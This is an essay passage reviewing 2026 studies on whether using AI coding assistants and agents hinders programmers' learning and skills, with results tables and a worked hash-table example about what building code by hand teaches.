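Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half worked with an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and half worked without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%.

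The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves.

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. The study is therefore about learning an unfamiliar tool, which experts also have to do. antirez was in a similar position when he built DwarfStar around models that were new to him.

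Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
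| Began with questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find or fix their errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people in the first row used the method closest to antirez's, and they scored well above the average for those who had no AI. That is encouraging for him, but there were only two of them. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

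A later experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variation on noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code. The students with the agent built a better first version but did much worse on questions about their own code. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of stronger students, but they understood less of it.

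Reading the agent's changes seems to have helped. Students who accepted them one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. But even the careful reviewers, who had known more at the start, scored below the chatbot group's average. This gives antirez some reason to doubt that checking an LLM's output is a good way to learn.

Asking for explanations did not help here, although it had with Trio. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64%, about the same as those who just pasted in the requirements. The groups are small and overlap, so this may be chance. The requests may also have been too general. Balepur and colleagues give "First, explain the whole project" as an example, and a question like that would not have revealed the fault in the shop's cache either. Beginners may not know enough to ask a more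 specific question.

antirez might answer that some of the quiz was about things programmers no longer need to know. Half of the questions asked students to recognise parts of their own code, which someone can forget and still control the ideas. The agent group also held up on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. It did worse at saying what a piece of code was for, which is harder to dismiss. When the students had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did not do much better than the other, although it had better code to start from.

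*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 55 students, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C. Students using ChatGPT scored 89% on three small tasks, and those using ordinary web search scored 69%. On questions about the work afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. The ChatGPT group spent 16 minutes on the tasks and the search group 24, which may explain part of the gap in those later scores.

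AI helped students learn in an experiment where those with and without it spent the same time on the task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study gene editing, blockchains or carbon capture and write an essay. On tests taken without AI, students who had been free to use it scored 7 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 4 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Programming is more of a practical skill than these topics, but controlling the ideas also requires knowing facts and concepts, such as how a model handles attention.

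Longer studies of programming students show little effect of AI on learning either way. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants. When the exam barred AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as those who had learned without it. They did much better only when the exam allowed it. The average may hide a modest benefit or harm. The studies also date from 2023 to 2025, before most students had agents that could do a whole assignment.

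Teachers have tried to make AI more useful by restricting it. A trial at the Technical University of Munich, summarised in *Knowledge Markers* (2026), compared students who had an AI tutor that gave advice but never the solution, students who had an ordinary LLM, and students who had no AI. Both AI groups got better marks on the exercise and were less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither learned more. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* still recommends the tutor because students have to do more of the thinking.

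Learners' own rules and effort may matter more than which tool they have. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a seven-week course for 33 master's students. Those who had made their own rules for when to use AI did better, whether their tool was restricted or unrestricted. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked AI for help did worse once it was gone, and those who had worked harder on their own improved more.

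*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests. Perhaps strong programmers use AI to practise more, while weaker ones use it to avoid practising. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the difference.

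These studies make it fairly likely that people learn little when they hand a task over to AI, but they do not show that writing code is the only way to learn to judge a design. Testing that would require training beginners for several years to direct agents without ever writing a program, then comparing their decisions with those of programmers who learned by writing code. None of these studies did this, so antirez's "we don't know, yet" still holds.

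### Whether experts lose the skill

In the autumn of 2026, programmers were also arguing about what happens to people who already know how to code. Botmonster Tech's *Stop writing code and you get worse at reviewing AI code* (2026) discusses an essay by the developer cekrem, who compares coding to music and sport and argues that people who stop writing code also get worse at reviewing it. Botmonster Tech recommends writing the riskiest tenth of the code by hand. Its evidence is anecdotal. In one case, AI-written changes twice locked a database table with 300 million rows, but that doesn't show the reviewers had lost skill.

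Other professions have better measurements. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. One of the researchers said more studies were needed to confirm the effect. In another case, accountants who had relied on automated software for more than ten years had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

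The only evidence Lenharo cites about programmers is the Trio experiment, which tested how well people learned something new, not whether they had lost an existing skill. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time but recorded their impressions, which can be badly wrong. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

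If antirez's ability to read code fades, he may not mind, because he practises judging designs every day and thinks that is the skill that matters. Nobody has tested whether skill at judging designs lasts once a person stops working with code. The doctors are a poor guide because they were losing the skill that AI had taken over.

Some evidence supports the optimists. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. About 37% described doing work they couldn't do before, and developers said they had learned new skills with AI. Choudhuri adds that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement. Experienced people may learn better this way. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior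 patent lawyers but not junior ones.

History also gives some support to the idea that expertise will change rather than disappear. hrih.si's *The compiler was supposed to end programming too* (2026) quotes a 1954 report in which IBM promised that the programming language FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Programmers stopped translating formulas into machine instructions by hand, but they moved on to larger problems and their numbers kept growing. Many good programmers today have never written machine instructions. However, they can usually ignore that level because compilers are very reliable, and agents are not yet that reliable.

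Beginners may also have fewer chances to gain experience at work. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. It warns that companies that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. AI may not be the only cause of the fall, and nobody seems to have measured what employers now expect juniors to know. But a shortage of first jobs would make antirez's exercises more important, since people can do them at home.

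### What building a hash table teaches

A hash table stores values in a row of numbered places so that a program can find each value quickly by its name. It uses a rule that turns the name into a number and the number into a place. A beginner might start with eight places, numbered 0 to 7, and add up the letters of each name, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, then divide the total by 8 and use the remainder as the place. "Bob" comes to 2 + 15 + 2 = 19, and 19 divided by 8 leaves a remainder of 3, so Bob's score goes in place 3.

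"Dan" also comes to 19, so it gets place 3, the same as "Bob". Programmers call this a collision. If the program simply puts Dan's score there, it overwrites Bob's. One way to deal with this is to keep a list of names and scores in each place, so that the program can find the right score.

| Name | Total | Place out of 8 | Place out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Eve | 32 | 0 | 0 |
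| Bob | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Dan | 19 | 3 | 3 |

The lists get slow to search as they grow. With a million names in eight places, each list has about 125,000 entries, and the program has to go through about half of them to find a name. So the table has to grow, and the program has to work out every name's place again. Abe and Eve share a place in a table of eight but not in one of sixteen. Bob and Dan will collide in a table of any size, because the rule gives them the same total. The beginner needs a better rule, and may realise that an attacker could slow the program down by sending it thousands of names with the same total.

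The beginner must also decide how much the table should grow. If it starts with eight places and doubles whenever it has as many names as places, storing a million names requires about a million moves of old entries, or about one per name. If it starts with 1,000 places and adds another 1,000 each time, it requires about 500 million moves, or 500 per name. An agent could describe either design by saying that the table grows when it is full, but someone who has built such a table would ask how much it grows.

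Even with doubling, the work is uneven. Most additions don't move any existing entries, but the last one to trigger a doubling has to move more than 500,000. In a database like Redis, which runs its commands one after another, all other users would have to wait. Redis avoids this by keeping both the old and new tables for a while and moving a few entries at a time. A programmer who knows about the problem can ask an agent what happens to other users while the table grows, and can judge the answer without reading the code.

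Readers who have followed this explanation could ask the same questions without having built anything, so writing code is not the only way to learn these ideas. But they read about each problem before they could run into it. Beginners who build the table themselves may forget to store the names, get Dan's score when they ask for Bob's, and have to work out why. This gives them practice in finding faults, which is where the people who used AI in the Trio experiment fell furthest behind. Building a small database would give them harder problems, such as what happens to the data if the power fails halfway through a save.

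An agent could write the whole table in seconds, but the beginner would then learn very little. The beginner would do better to use an LLM like the seven people in the Trio experiment, who asked about concepts but wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves. Afterwards, the beginner could have an agent build its own version and read that code. They would probably learn more from it than from reviewing a customer's website, because they would already have faced the same decisions.
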